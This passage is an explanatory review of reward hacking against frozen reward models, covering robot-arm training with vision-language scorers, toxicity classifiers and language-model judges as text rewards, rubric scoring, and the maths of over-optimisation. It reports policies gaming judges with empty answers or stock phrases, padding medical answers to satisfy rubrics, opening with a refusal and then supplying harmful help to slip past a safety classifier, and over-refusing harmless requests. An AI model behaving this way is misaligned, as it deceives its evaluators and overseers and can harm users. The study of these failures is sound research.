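where TNR, the true negative rate, is the share of unfinished clips that the model rejects, and TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of finished clips that it accepts. Removing one percentage point of false positives is worth as much as going from accepting no successes to accepting all of them. An instruction that makes the model reject everything already scores 1 out of a possible 1.01, and a search that finds one rarely gets away from it. Gumbsch and colleagues therefore run the search ten times and keep the best result.

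The table gives the error rates they report before and after the search.

| Task | Finished clips accepted | Unfinished clips accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Put a can in its container | 100% → 68.8% | 26.1% → 0% |
| Put a nut on a peg | 0.6% → 14.9% | 5.3% → 0% |
| Pull a box with a stick | 0% → 41.3% | 0% → 0% |
| Put a square nut on a square peg | 33.3% → 6.7% | 1.4% → 0% |

These results come from the same clips that guided the search, and every clip came from an attempt that eventually succeeded, so they don't show what the model would output when a half-trained policy drops the can or knocks over the peg. The trained policies are better evidence. Across four Meta-World tasks with ten runs each, the new instructions raised success rates by up to 40 percent. On the task of pushing a mug under a coffee machine, the policies did nearly as well as those trained on the true reward. Policies for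 the can and the square nut also improved, although the new instruction for the square nut made the model miss more successes. This fits the earlier finding that false positives do more harm than missed successes.

Gumbsch and colleagues also trained a real robot arm to put a lid on a pot. Averaged over three runs, the success rate after about 100 episodes was 20 percent higher with the rewritten instruction than with the original, and about the same as with a hand-written test of the arm's position.

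The instructions the search found are often odd. One describes a blue stick as red. The instruction for the mug requires a small green dot near the spout, probably the simulator's marker for the goal. In a second search for the box-closing task, the new instruction requires the robot to have lifted the closed box off the table, which was not part of the task. The resulting policies still did about as well as the others. These instructions seem to pick out whatever the model can recognise in pictures of success. They resemble innate cues, which also need only correlate with the right thing in familiar surroundings. Gumbsch and colleagues warn that an instruction may stop working if the camera or the lighting changes.

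Wording affects other rewards too. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) reports that paraphrasing an instruction can reverse a model's evaluation of the same attempt. In one of Fu and colleagues' tests, an agent tended to learn faster with the instruction "Grab the white handle and open the green drawer" than with "Open a drawer".

Using a larger model did not make up for a poor instruction. When Gumbsch and colleagues replaced the 8-billion-parameter model with the 32-billion-parameter one on two of the Meta-World tasks, the policies were no better or even worse. Showing the model the full video or a sample demonstration, or asking it to explain its answer, also made the policies worse.

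### Training real robots

Lee and colleagues tested two frozen models as rewards for a real robot arm. Google trained the first, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, to reason about robots and physical scenes. Lee and colleagues made the second, RoboReward 8B, by further training Qwen3-VL on about 45,000 scored robot videos. Most existing recordings show successes, so they created failures by cutting videos short or pairing them with instructions that the robot had not carried out. When they left these artificial failures out of the training data for a smaller version, its average error rose from 0.85 to 1.45 points.

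The arm began with a policy that rarely succeeded at either of two new tasks. After training with each reward, it attempted each task 20 times.

| Source of reward | Toy monkey moved onto towel | Drawer opened |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |

With 20 attempts, the difference between 5 and 10 percent is a single success, so training with Gemini may not have helped on the first task, but it clearly helped on the second. RoboReward 8B did better on both tasks but still fell short of a person. Its training on robot videos is the obvious explanation, though two tasks are too few to rule out others.

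Gumbsch and colleagues had much less success with RoboReward 8B in Meta-World, where it produced no policy that succeeded consistently. Rescaling the rewards or reducing them to success or failure didn't help. They suggest that a model trained on videos of real robots may not carry over to their simulation. If so, this is another form of the humanoid's problem, in which simulated images fall outside what the model has learned to score.

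Lee and colleagues argue that a reward model's accuracy on recorded attempts predicts well how useful it will be in training. Across three simulated tasks, they found a correlation of 0.83 between a model's accuracy and the final performance of policies trained with it. But a model with high average accuracy can still make an error that is rare in the recorded attempts and becomes common during training.

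### The wrong drawer

In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. The reward came from one of two frozen models that score robot videos, RoboReward 8B or Robometer. They used the simulator to record what the arm did. Before training, the arm opened the middle drawer in 17.2 percent of attempts. In another 14.1 percent, it failed but pulled the upper drawer further open. The table shows how training changed these rates, in percentage points.

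| Reward | Right drawer | Wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward 8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| True task completion | +13.9 | +1.6 |

Training with Robometer had problems that neither the success rate nor a test of the model's overall accuracy would have revealed. On attempts by the starting policy, Robometer scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 85 percent of the time. When the failure was an attempt that opened the wrong drawer, this fell to 54 percent, little better than chance. The overall figure was high because in most failures the arm achieved very little, and Robometer gave those attempts low scores.

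Robometer seems to detect that a drawer is opening, but not whether it is the one named in the instruction. When Luo and colleagues changed the instruction to name the upper drawer, Robometer still gave higher scores to attempts that had opened the middle one. Opening either drawer earned far more reward than the average attempt, so the policy learned to open the wrong drawer.

The policies trained on Robometer also opened the wrong drawer more often on a real arm. Luo and colleagues ran the simulation-trained policies on the arm without further training, with 120 attempts for each reward. The starting policy opened the wrong drawer in 8.3 percent of attempts, the policies trained on Robometer in 24.2 percent, and those trained on true completion in 10 percent.

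Luo and colleagues propose a way to predict, without a training run, whether a reward model will reinforce attempts on the wrong object. Someone labels a few hundred attempts by the starting policy, and the reward model scores them. Attempts on the wrong object should become more common with training if they score higher on average than the attempts they would replace. The test predicted the outcome correctly in all nine of their studies, and in seven they had made the prediction before training. One study involved stacking a red cube beside a similar-looking decoy. In the arrangement the test had flagged, training with Robometer raised the share of attempts that stacked the decoy from 20 to 69 percent. In the two other arrangements, this share fell to zero.

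They also found a fix that leaves the reward model unchanged. After each attempt, the simulator returns every object the instruction doesn't name to its starting position and redraws the scene for Robometer to score. If the arm wrongly opened only the upper drawer, the new pictures show that drawer in its starting position, so the attempt gets a low reward. Policies trained this way improved about as much as those trained on true completion, and on the real arm they opened the wrong drawer in 10.8 percent of attempts. The fix requires a simulator, so it can't be used when a robot trains in the real world.

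## How do toxicity classifiers and language-model judges work as rewards for text?

A program can't check whether a message is abusive or medical advice is sound the way it can check which drawer the robot arm opened in a simulator. Engineers who train language models therefore often take the reward from a toxicity classifier or a language-model judge.

### From a sampled text to an update

A toxicity classifier is trained on comments that people have labelled as abusive or acceptable. For a new text, it outputs a probability p that the text is toxic, and the reward can be 1 − p. *Reward Modeling for Mitigating Toxicity in Transformer-based Language Models* (Faal, Schmitt and Yu, 2022) used a toxicity-based reward to make GPT-2, an early text generator, less toxic. Newer safety classifiers detect a wider range of harmful content, including help with crimes, and can supply a reward in the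 same way.

In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026; not the RoboReward team) trained two small open chat models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The reward came from Jev, a commercial model that answers a fixed question with a probability instead of text. The training prompts included harmful requests.

1. The policy writes eight responses to the same request.
2. Jev reads the request with each response and returns the probability p that the response would help someone do harm. The reward r is 1 − p.
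3. The training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares each reward with the rest of its group by computing A = (r − mean) / (standard deviation), where the standard deviation measures how spread out the eight rewards are.
4. The algorithm makes responses with a positive A more probable and the others less probable, subject to a small KL penalty.

Suppose a user wants help insulting a neighbour, and the policy writes four responses: a flat refusal (reward 0.95), a polite letter of complaint (0.90), vague remarks about neighbours (0.85) and the insult (0.10). The mean is 0.70 and the standard deviation about 0.40, so the values of A are 0.62, 0.50, 0.37 and −1.49. Training makes the insult less likely, as intended, but it also promotes the refusal more than the letter, even though most people would find the letter more useful.

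### Refusals, thin answers and misleading openings

A detector of something bad, such as a toxicity classifier, gives its best score whenever the bad thing is absent. The easiest way for a language model to score well is therefore to write very little, such as an empty answer, a stock refusal or a few vague sentences. An animal that fears snakes could similarly avoid them by staying in its burrow, but hunger would soon drive it out, whereas a model trained only on a toxicity score has no second signal that pushes it to write something useful.

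Lee and Moon's team therefore used a different reward for harmless requests, 1 minus Jev's probability that the response was a refusal. In another version, they added Jev's helpfulness rating for these responses to the reward. The table gives the results of two runs for each version, in percent. The harmless requests in the third column sound harmful, and a separate language model chose between answers for the last column.

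| Policy and reward | Harmful requests that succeeded | Harmless requests refused | Answers preferred to the starting model's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, before training | 28.7 | 28.7 | 50 |
| Llama, harm and refusal | 4.0 / 15.3 | 25.6 / 15.7 | 22.7 / 34.1 |
| Llama, with helpfulness | 1.7 / 3.3 | 42.8 / 22.9 | 59.4 / 53.2 |
| Qwen, before training | 24.0 | 17.9 | 50 |
| Qwen, harm and refusal | 5.3 / 4.7 | 47.8 / 76.9 | 16.8 / 19.7 |
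| Qwen, with helpfulness | 2.7 / 11.7 | 70.2 / 26.6 | 44.1 / 46.5 |

The penalty for refusing did not keep the answers useful, since a response can avoid refusing and still say little. Adding the helpfulness rating restored most of the lost usefulness, and Llama's answers were then preferred to the starting model's even though they were shorter. Qwen still refused many more harmless requests than before training. No one checked the preferences against human ones, so I wouldn't give much weight to a figure like 53.2 percent.

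Replacing Jev with WildGuard, an open safety classifier, as the reward led to a different problem. On one measure of harmfulness, Llama was slightly worse after training than before. Lee and colleagues also used a language model to monitor for harmful responses that WildGuard confidently passed as safe. By that model's judgments, these responses became more common in both runs, clearly in one, where they rose from 0.95 to 2.01 percent of responses to harmful requests. Most of the responses behind this rise opened with a refusal and then supplied what the user had asked for. A second monitoring model missed most of them, and no person checked them, but an opening refusal is an obvious cue for a classifier to rely on too heavily.

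The form of the reward also matters. In one version, Lee and colleagues rounded Jev's probability, giving a response 1 if p was below 0.5 and 0 otherwise. On Llama, all eight responses then got the same reward in 92 percent of the groups for harmful requests, compared with 70 to 75 percent with the unrounded probability. When all rewards in a group are equal, every A is zero and the policy learns nothing from that group. Harmful responses that Jev confidently passed became more common in both runs with the rounded reward, by about 1.5 percentage points, but fell from 1.48 to 0.54 percent in the main run with the unrounded probability. The usual benchmark would not have shown this difference, because the share of harmful requests that succeeded fell with either reward.

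### What else falls with the toxicity score

*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) found that simple methods lowered automatic toxicity scores very effectively. But when a strongly detoxified model still produced text with a high score, human raters often disagreed that the text was toxic. Lowering such a model's score further mostly removes text that people don't object to. The detoxified models also became worse at modelling text about marginalised groups and text in their dialects.

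In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues found the same kind of loss for African American English and text that mentions minority identities. They traced it to the classifiers' training data, where dialect features and the names of minority groups occur disproportionately often in text labelled toxic. A classifier can learn to treat these as signs of toxicity, much as an innate detector responds to three dark blobs whether or not they belong to a face.

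The two papers' methods filtered out toxic text or steered the model away from it during writing, without using reinforcement learning. A policy trained with GRPO could be even more sensitive to a small bias, because GRPO divides by the spread of the rewards. Suppose all eight responses to a question are harmless, but the classifier gives four of them a toxicity of 0.02 and the other four, written in a dialect, 0.05. The values of A are then 0.94 and −0.94. They would be the same if the toxicities were 0.02 and 0.92. When nothing else distinguishes the responses, a bias of three percentage points therefore pushes the policy away from the dialect as strongly as GRPO would push it away from real abuse.

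### From a preference model to a direct judge

A classifier detects what its training labels described, while a language-model judge can apply any standard that can be written in a prompt. There are two main ways to turn the judge's judgements into a reward.

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) used a language-model judge to produce training data. The judge compared pairs of responses and chose the one that better followed a written principle, such as being harmless. A separate preference model, trained on these choices and on human judgements of helpfulness, then supplied the reward for reinforcement learning, so the judge was not used at that stage.

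Harrison Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, also tried leaving out the preference model, a method they call direct RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback). An off-the-shelf language model reads each new response and rates it from 1 to 10. The reward uses the probability that the model gives to every possible rating, not just the likeliest one:

s = Σ i · P(i | x, y)

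Here x is the prompt, y is the response, and i runs from 1 to 10. If the judge assigns probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2 to ratings of 7, 8 and 9, then s is 7.9. Rescaling s to run from −1 to 1 gives a reward of 0.53.

A preference model learns from responses that an earlier model wrote, so it may become less accurate as the policy's writing changes. The direct method avoids this problem because its off-the-shelf judge does not depend on those responses. In one test, people more often preferred the direct method's summaries to those of a policy trained through a preference model of the same size. However, the judge has to read every response during training, which can take far more compute than running a small preference model.

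A policy trained with a preference model or a judge can sometimes earn reward more easily by pleasing the reader than by being right. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found that a preference model sometimes favoured a well-written response that agreed with a user's mistake over a correct one. This should be less of a problem in mathematics, where the judge can compare each response with a known answer, but even these judges make errors that policies learn to exploit.

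### Empty answers marked as correct

In an experiment by Li, Wu and Liu (2025), reported in *AdvJudge-Zero*, training against a judge collapsed in 5 of 10 runs on mathematics problems and in 3 of 10 runs on an easier set of problems. Across both sets, 88 percent of the false positives were empty outputs. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards, includes the 5 of 10 and 88 percent figures in its summary.

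The policy was a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, and the judge was Qwen3-30B, about sixty times as large. The judge was given the problem, the policy's response and the correct answer, and decided whether the response was correct. In each run the policy wrote 8,000 responses, and Li and colleagues counted a run as collapsed if the judge accepted at least 200 wrong ones (2.5 percent), so "collapse" can describe a fairly mild case. The ten runs on the harder problems averaged 655 accepted wrong responses, with a standard deviation of 1,286, and in five of them the policy's responses averaged fewer than 30 words by the end.

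Across both sets of problems, the judge accepted 13,190 wrong responses, 11,594 of which were blank. It's odd that a capable judge would accept a blank response when its prompt includes the correct answer. The judge may do so because the correct answer is then the only one in the prompt, which leaves it nothing to reject.

Li and colleagues then trained the judge to reject strings it had wrongly accepted, and froze it again. None of the twenty runs with this judge collapsed, and on the harder problems the average number of accepted wrong responses fell from 655 to 42. Two of the ten runs on those problems still drifted towards very short responses. A larger policy, with 7 billion parameters, exploited the original judge less, getting between 96 and 191 wrong responses accepted in each of three runs. Another judge, built for checking answers, did worse than the original. All five runs against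 it collapsed because, when a solution broke off before giving an answer, the judge made one up and marked it correct.

Policies can also learn to produce text that has the form of an answer but not the content. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which a judge tended to accept phrases that introduce a chain of reasoning, and 94 percent of the policy's outputs became "Thought Process:".

### Which flaw does a policy find?

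A judge may have many such flaws, and a policy may never find most of them. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tried to predict which one a policy would exploit first. Training can reinforce a bad output only if the policy sometimes produces it and the judge sometimes accepts it. With 256 responses per update, the expected number of rewarded examples is

exposure = 256 × (how often the policy produces it) × (how often the judge accepts it)

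If 2 percent of the responses consist of a lone bracket and the judge accepts 60 percent of these, the exposure is 3.1. If 1 percent consist of a phrase like "Thought process:" and the judge accepts 90 percent of these, the exposure is 2.3. The policy should exploit the bracket first, even though the judge accepts the phrase at a higher rate.

The policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B, hardly ever produced such outputs on its own. Only 19 of its 174,760 sampled responses matched any of the 14 patterns in the study. So Lyu and colleagues first fine-tuned it on data in which these patterns replaced about a quarter of the answers, and then trained it with GRPO against seven judges, with a judge's verdict as the only reward. In 12 of 21 runs on hard problems, the policy learned to exploit a flaw in the judge, but it did so in none of the 12 runs on easy ones. In all 12 runs with exploitation, the policy settled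 on the pattern with the highest exposure, which was also the pattern the judge accepted most often in only six of them. In six further runs, with just two patterns making up less than 4 percent of the fine-tuning data, exposure again predicted which pattern the policy would exploit every time.

Difficulty matters because of the way GRPO compares responses. If q is the share of a group of eight that the judge accepts, each accepted response gets

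A = √(7(1 − q) / 8q)

An exploit gets the strongest reinforcement on problems that the policy can't solve legitimately. On a hard problem, a worthless response that the judge accepts may be the only success in its group of eight, so the success rate q is 1/8 and the advantage A is 2.5. On an easy problem where six of the eight responses succeed, A is only 0.5.

A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers poorly predicted whether a policy would exploit it. On hard problems, policies exploited one judge with a balanced accuracy of 97.9 percent in all three of its runs, but exploited the less accurate model it was made from (93.3 percent) in only one. Accuracy still matters somewhat. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which judges with accuracy of 81 percent or less made a policy worse than before training, while those with 92 percent or more improved it.

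Without the fine-tuning, none of three control runs led to exploitation within 300 updates. This seems to conflict with the collapses in Li and colleagues' experiment, where nobody had taught the policy to write empty responses. Li and colleagues' policy was smaller and solved few of the problems, and their training lasted longer and made larger changes at each update. Any of these could explain the difference. I take Lyu and colleagues' results as good evidence about which flaw a policy ends up exploiting, but weak evidence about how often exploitation happens in ordinary training.

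### Scoring against a rubric

Advice and explanations seldom have one correct answer for a judge to compare. For these, engineers often write a rubric, a list of criteria for the particular prompt. The judge decides whether the response meets each criterion, and the reward is

R = Σ wₖ gₖ / Σ wₖ

where gₖ is 1 if the judge credits criterion k and 0 if not, and wₖ is the weight of that criterion.

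Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model on medical and science questions with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 updates, a panel of three much stronger models checked the criteria that the training judge had newly started to credit. A credit counted as wrong only if all three rejected it. With the weak judge, the share of wrong credits rose from 39 to 65 percent on medical questions and from 63 to 75 percent on science questions. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15 and 28 percent and showed no upward trend. Policies with two and four times as many parameters exploited the weak judge just as much.

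The two judges made the same kinds of errors, though the weak one made about seven times as many. They gave full credit when a response met only part of a criterion, credited things it implied but never stated, or accepted something that matched only the criterion's general topic. For example, a judge might credit a response that names only a drug when the criterion requires both the drug and its main side effect.

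Some of the damage comes from the rubric, because even a good judge will reward the wrong things if it faithfully applies a bad rubric. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment, judges given the rubric preferred the policy trained with the strong judge to the untrained model. Gupta and Joshi report that judges without the rubric preferred the untrained model on 78.4 percent of prompts. The trained policy's responses were more complete, but less accurate, less concise and less relevant.

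*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) argues that much of the problem comes from adding up the criteria. Suppose a rubric for a question about a baby with a fever has ten equally weighted criteria, one of which is telling the parents when to seek urgent care. A response that omits this advice but meets six other criteria scores 0.6, while a short response that includes that advice and meets two others scores 0.3. The policy can therefore make up for missing the most important criterion by meeting enough easy ones.

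The paper tested this with Qwen3-4B and two scores from HealthBench, a public test of medical answers. Coverage, the score on detailed criteria written for each question, rose from 26.6 to 32.1 during training. Appropriateness, the score on criteria that physicians agreed on and that training did not use, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Responses became four times as long. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained policy replied with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria. One of these was that the advice to see a doctor should not be buried in verbose text.

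Cutting the responses by 42 percent did not improve their appropriateness, although length seems the obvious cause of the problem. A stronger KL penalty restored appropriateness only when it was so strong that the policy stopped learning. Changing how the reward combined the criteria helped more. The paper sorts the criteria into a few groups and gives credit for a group only if the response meets every criterion in it. If a response meets each criterion i independently with probability pᵢ, the expected credit from a group is its total weight multiplied by all of its pᵢ. For example, the policy might never meet one criterion in a group of three that each have a weight of 1. Learning to always meet it would add about 2.4 (3 × 0.9 × 0.9) if the policy already meets each of the others 90 percent of the time, but only 0.03 if it meets each of them 10 percent of the time. Under a simple sum, it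 would add 1 in both cases.

Grouping the original criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. The paper's full method, ProRubric, also adds a condition to each group, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels the group's credit. It reached a coverage of 35.0 and an appropriateness of 36.8. The untrained model's appropriateness was 54.1, so most of the loss remained.

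Mahmoud and colleagues also checked their policy on HealthBench. Its score peaked after 200 updates and then declined with the weak judge, but kept rising with the strong judge. The decline is good evidence that the weak judge's reward had stopped being useful, but the continued rise is weaker evidence of better answers, because *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found that one HealthBench score can rise while another, based on what physicians consider essential, falls by half.

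### Checking with a second judge

Most of these studies detect reward hacking by comparing the training judge with a better one. Every 20 updates, *Rubric Dropout* (2026) grades the same responses with the training judge and a better judge from a different model family, then measures how much the training judge overrates them. The change in this gap over time is more informative than its size, because a training judge that always scores slightly too high adds the same amount at every check.

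This works only if the second judge doesn't make the same errors. In a small test in *Jev-as-a-Reward*, people labelled 200 responses from late in training and found ten harmful ones that Jev had confidently passed as safe. GPT-4o-mini caught none of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, which are far stronger, caught only one. The ten were difficult for people too, and at most one of the two annotators marked each of them as harmful. But a second opinion would be most useful in such cases. In another study that Gupta and Joshi review, policies trained against judges that reason before scoring learned to write responses that fooled the stronger judge used for evaluation.

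Judges can also disagree about whether training helped. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* asked two models, without giving them a rubric, to compare responses from before and after training. The judges agreed on medical questions, where they preferred the untrained model in 66 and 94 percent of comparisons, and on creative and other writing, where both almost always preferred the trained one. On science questions, one judge preferred the untrained model in 1 percent of comparisons and the other in 90 percent, so the conclusion from a single judge would have depended on which one was used.

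Using one model for both training and evaluation weakens the check further. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, trained models to answer questions about charts. In one version, a frozen vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-235B, judged whether the chart supported the response. The reward rose by 1 if it did and fell by 1 otherwise, in addition to points for matching a reference answer. The share of responses counted as reward hacking fell from 10.0 to 8.5 percent. But the same model also identified the reward hacking, so it would probably have missed any unsupported claim that it had wrongly accepted during training.

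Yao and colleagues contrast this with a cruder reward that checked for keywords from a list of objects in the picture. That reward raised the hacking rate from 25.5 to 27.7 percent. They conclude that visual evidence helps only if the checker is reliable. This is plausible, but the keyword reward was used for a different task, deciding which questions about images were safe to answer, which could explain some of the difference.

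Mahmoud and colleagues propose a measure that needs no second judge. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, have the policy write some responses, and compute the probability it assigns to those responses with and without the rubric. The two probabilities move closer together as the policy learns to write as if the rubric were in its prompt. Across the four main runs, the measure's correlation with the panel's scores ranged from 0.91 to 0.97. With the weak judge, the measure stopped improving midway through training, while the judge's reward kept rising almost to the end. The measure could therefore show when to stop training against a weak judge, but it could not show that the rubric omits something important, because it measures only how well the policy has learned the rubric.

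## Why does optimisation find a detector's errors?

### Gull chicks and a striped rod

Gull chicks beg for food by pecking at the red patch on a parent's bill. In 1948 the biologist Niko Tinbergen reported how often herring gull chicks pecked at models whose patches differed in colour and position. In the original data the chicks pecked more at a black patch than a red one, though people often cite the experiment as proof that they prefer red. Tinbergen later attributed this result to his mistake of showing the red-patched model more often than the others. He adjusted his figures for this but never ran the corrected experiment.

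In *Tinbergen revisited* (2009), the biologists ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues tested chicks with Tinbergen's original procedure and with one that showed every model equally often. Red was the favourite only in the second. In the original procedure, the chicks saw the red patch more often and lost interest in it.

The red patch is the natural cue, but chicks can respond more strongly to an artificial one. According to Hailman's *Pecking of Laughing Gull Chicks*, Tinbergen and Perdeck reported in 1950 that herring gull chicks responded more to a very long, thin model bill than to a normal one. Ross-Smith's *Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus* (2009) reports that chicks of that species peck faster at a supernormal stimulus, a long, thin red rod with three white stripes at the end, than at a parent's bill.

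It is less clear why the rod works so well. Tinbergen and Perdeck thought that it matched the angle at which a chick crouching in the nest first sees the bill, but Ross-Smith found little support for this. Her chicks also chose food that was red, thin or striped, so the response may partly reflect a preference that helps them pick out food. If so, pecking at the rod is less of a mistake than it looks. However, she could not rule out that the effect is a useless by-product of the chick's nervous system.

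Supernormal stimuli also turn up outside experiments. Gwynne and Rentz described in 1983 how Australian jewel beetles courted beer bottles.

No gull has a striped rod for a bill, so a chick's excessive response to one does it no harm in the wild. Experimenters found the response by trying one dummy after another and counting the pecks. In reinforcement learning, the training algorithm runs this search automatically, often over thousands of rounds. A frozen reward model also gives the same input the same score every time, whereas the chicks pecked less at a dummy they had seen too often.

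### Why accuracy on a test gives no guarantee

Engineers usually check a reward model on a set of labelled examples. Suppose these come from the starting model, and let ε be the share of its outputs that are false positives. After training, the share is

q = Σ π(y) = Σ π₀(y) · [π(y) / π₀(y)]

where both sums run over the false positives only. The test measures the sum of the π₀(y) terms, which is ε. It puts no limit on the ratio in brackets, which is how many times more likely training has made each output.

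If ε is 1 in 10,000, a test on 1,000 random outputs will contain no false positives about nine times out of ten. The reward model could then get a perfect score on the test. But if a policy learned to produce only false positives, the reward model would be wrong every time.

The policy need not move very far from the starting model for this to happen. Raising the share of false positives from ε to q requires a KL divergence of at least

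q · log(q / ε) + (1 − q) · log[(1 − q) / (1 − ε)]

With ε at 1 in 10,000, the KL divergence is 3.9 nats for a policy that produces the false positive half the time and 9.2 for one that produces nothing else. The divergence grows with the logarithm of 1/ε, so making the error ten times rarer adds only 2.3 to the second figure.

A labelled test can also miss kinds of output that the starting model almost never produces. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), describes how strong optimisation moves a policy towards outputs that were scarce in the reward model's training data, where superficial features that usually accompany quality can dominate the score. For instance, pictures with their captions written across them are rare among ordinary photographs, but an image generator can learn to produce only pictures of that kind.

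A checker can become much less accurate when the outputs it checks come from a different generator, even if no generator was trained against the reward. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a checker without a reference answer rejected 68 percent of wrong answers from a weak generator, but only 17 percent as the generator got stronger. They point out that measurements on a fixed set of outputs may therefore understate the number of exploitable errors, though nobody has tested this directly during reinforcement learning.

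### What the KL penalty does to a rare error

A KL penalty might seem to protect against rare errors. How much it does so depends on the formula given earlier, in which the best policy's probability for each output is proportional to π₀(y) · exp(r(y) / β). To derive the formula, write the training objective for a single prompt as

J(π) = Σ π(y) · r(y) − β · Σ π(y) · log[π(y) / π₀(y)]

Now define a second policy,

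π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y) / β) / Z

where Z is the sum of π₀(y) · exp(r(y) / β) over all outputs, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(y) = β · log[π*(y) / π₀(y)] + β · log Z

Putting this into the formula for J cancels the π₀ terms and leaves

J(π) = β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term does not depend on the policy. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two policies are identical, so J is highest when π equals π*.

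Suppose a false positive has a starting probability of 1 in 10,000 and scores 0.5 above the honest outputs, which all score the same. With the penalty β set to 0.1, its odds rise by a factor of e⁵, or 148, and it makes up about 1.5 percent of outputs. With β = 0.05, the factor is e¹⁰, or 22,026, and its share is about 69 percent. Halving the penalty has such a large effect because the odds depend exponentially on 1/β. The false positive becomes more common than the honest outputs when β falls below about 0.054, but an engineer who doesn't know the error exists can't calculate this threshold.

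In that example, training can only do harm because the starting model is already almost perfect. A more realistic starting model fails most of the time. Suppose 20 percent of its outputs are good and score 1, one in 10,000 is a false positive and scores 1.5, and the rest are failures that score 0. The table gives the best policy for each penalty size.

| β | Good outputs | False positives | Average proxy reward |
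|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 20% | 0.01% | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 65% | 0.09% | 0.65 |
| 0.2 | 97% | 0.6% | 0.98 |
| 0.1 | 93% | 7% | 1.03 |
| 0.05 | 8% | 92% | 1.46 |

As the penalty weakens, the proxy reward keeps rising, while the share of good outputs climbs to 97 percent and then collapses. At first, almost all the gain in reward comes from replacing failures with good outputs. Once few failures are left, only producing the false positive can raise the reward much further.

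Real training may stop well short of the best policy. The policy also learns only from outputs it produces. With 256 responses per update, an output with a probability of 1 in 10,000 appears about once every 39 updates, so training may end before the policy has learned much from it.

### Measuring the rise and fall

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) ran the founding experiment on over-optimisation in language models, reported in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Tracking the true reward during training would have taken too many human judgements, so they used a large reward model, with 6 billion parameters, in place of people. They treated its score, which they called the "gold" reward, as the true reward.

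1. The gold model compared pairs of responses to the same prompt and marked the better one in each, giving 100,000 comparisons.
2. Gao and colleagues trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons. These were the proxies.
3. They optimised a language model's responses against each proxy.
4. They scored the results with the gold model.

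They used two optimisation methods, best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning. In best-of-n sampling, the policy generates n responses and the response with the highest proxy score is selected. The policy's weights don't change, but selection alone produces a KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n from the starting model. They ran reinforcement learning mostly without a KL penalty.

With both methods, the gold reward first rose and later fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the curves that fitted best were

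best-of-n: R(d) = d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d · (a − b · log d)

R is the gain in gold reward, and a and b are fitted numbers that differ between the methods and between proxies. Roughly, a measures how fast the gold reward rises at first, and b measures how strongly over-optimisation lowers it.

Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is a − 2bd, so the peak is at d = a / 2b and its height is a² / 4b. For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b − b · log d, so the peak is at d = exp(a/b − 1) and its height is b times that distance. Optimisation has wiped out the whole gain at four times the peak's KL divergence for best-of-n, and at about 7.4 times for reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right very close to the start, where its slope is infinite, but Gao and colleagues chose it because the alternatives they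 tried fitted worse.

Gao and colleagues settled on their formula for best-of-n using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the gold reward for values up to 60,000. Picking the best of 60,000 responses gives a KL divergence of about 10, slightly more than the 9.2 needed to take an error from 1 in 10,000 of a policy's responses to all of them.

Larger proxies and more training data both gave higher gold rewards and less over-optimisation. The larger policy did not exploit the proxy more, though Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their peak gold scores at almost the same KL divergence, with about the same gap between proxy and gold scores.

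Gao and colleagues found that adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning did not improve the gold reward at a given distance from the starting model. The penalty acted like stopping training early, which fits the calculation above. They warn that the result may depend on their training settings.

The fall in gold reward needs an explanation, because random scoring errors alone would not produce it. Suppose the proxy score is the true reward plus independent noise, and both follow a normal distribution. Then selecting for a higher proxy score raises the expected true reward by

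Var(true) / [Var(true) + Var(noise)]

for each point of proxy score. If the two variances are equal, half of every gain is real. Optimising harder becomes wasteful under this assumption, but never harmful. For the true reward to fall, the errors must get worse as the policy moves away from familiar outputs. Gao and colleagues suggest answer length as an example. If longer answers are better throughout the proxy's training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

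The main weakness of the experiment is the gold model. It has the same general design as the proxies, so it may share errors with them that would not show up in the gold score. The study also doesn't cover cases where human judgements themselves fail to capture what people want. Gao and colleagues did not expect their GPT-3-series models to be capable of deliberately manipulating a reward model, so they advise caution in extending the curves to stronger models.

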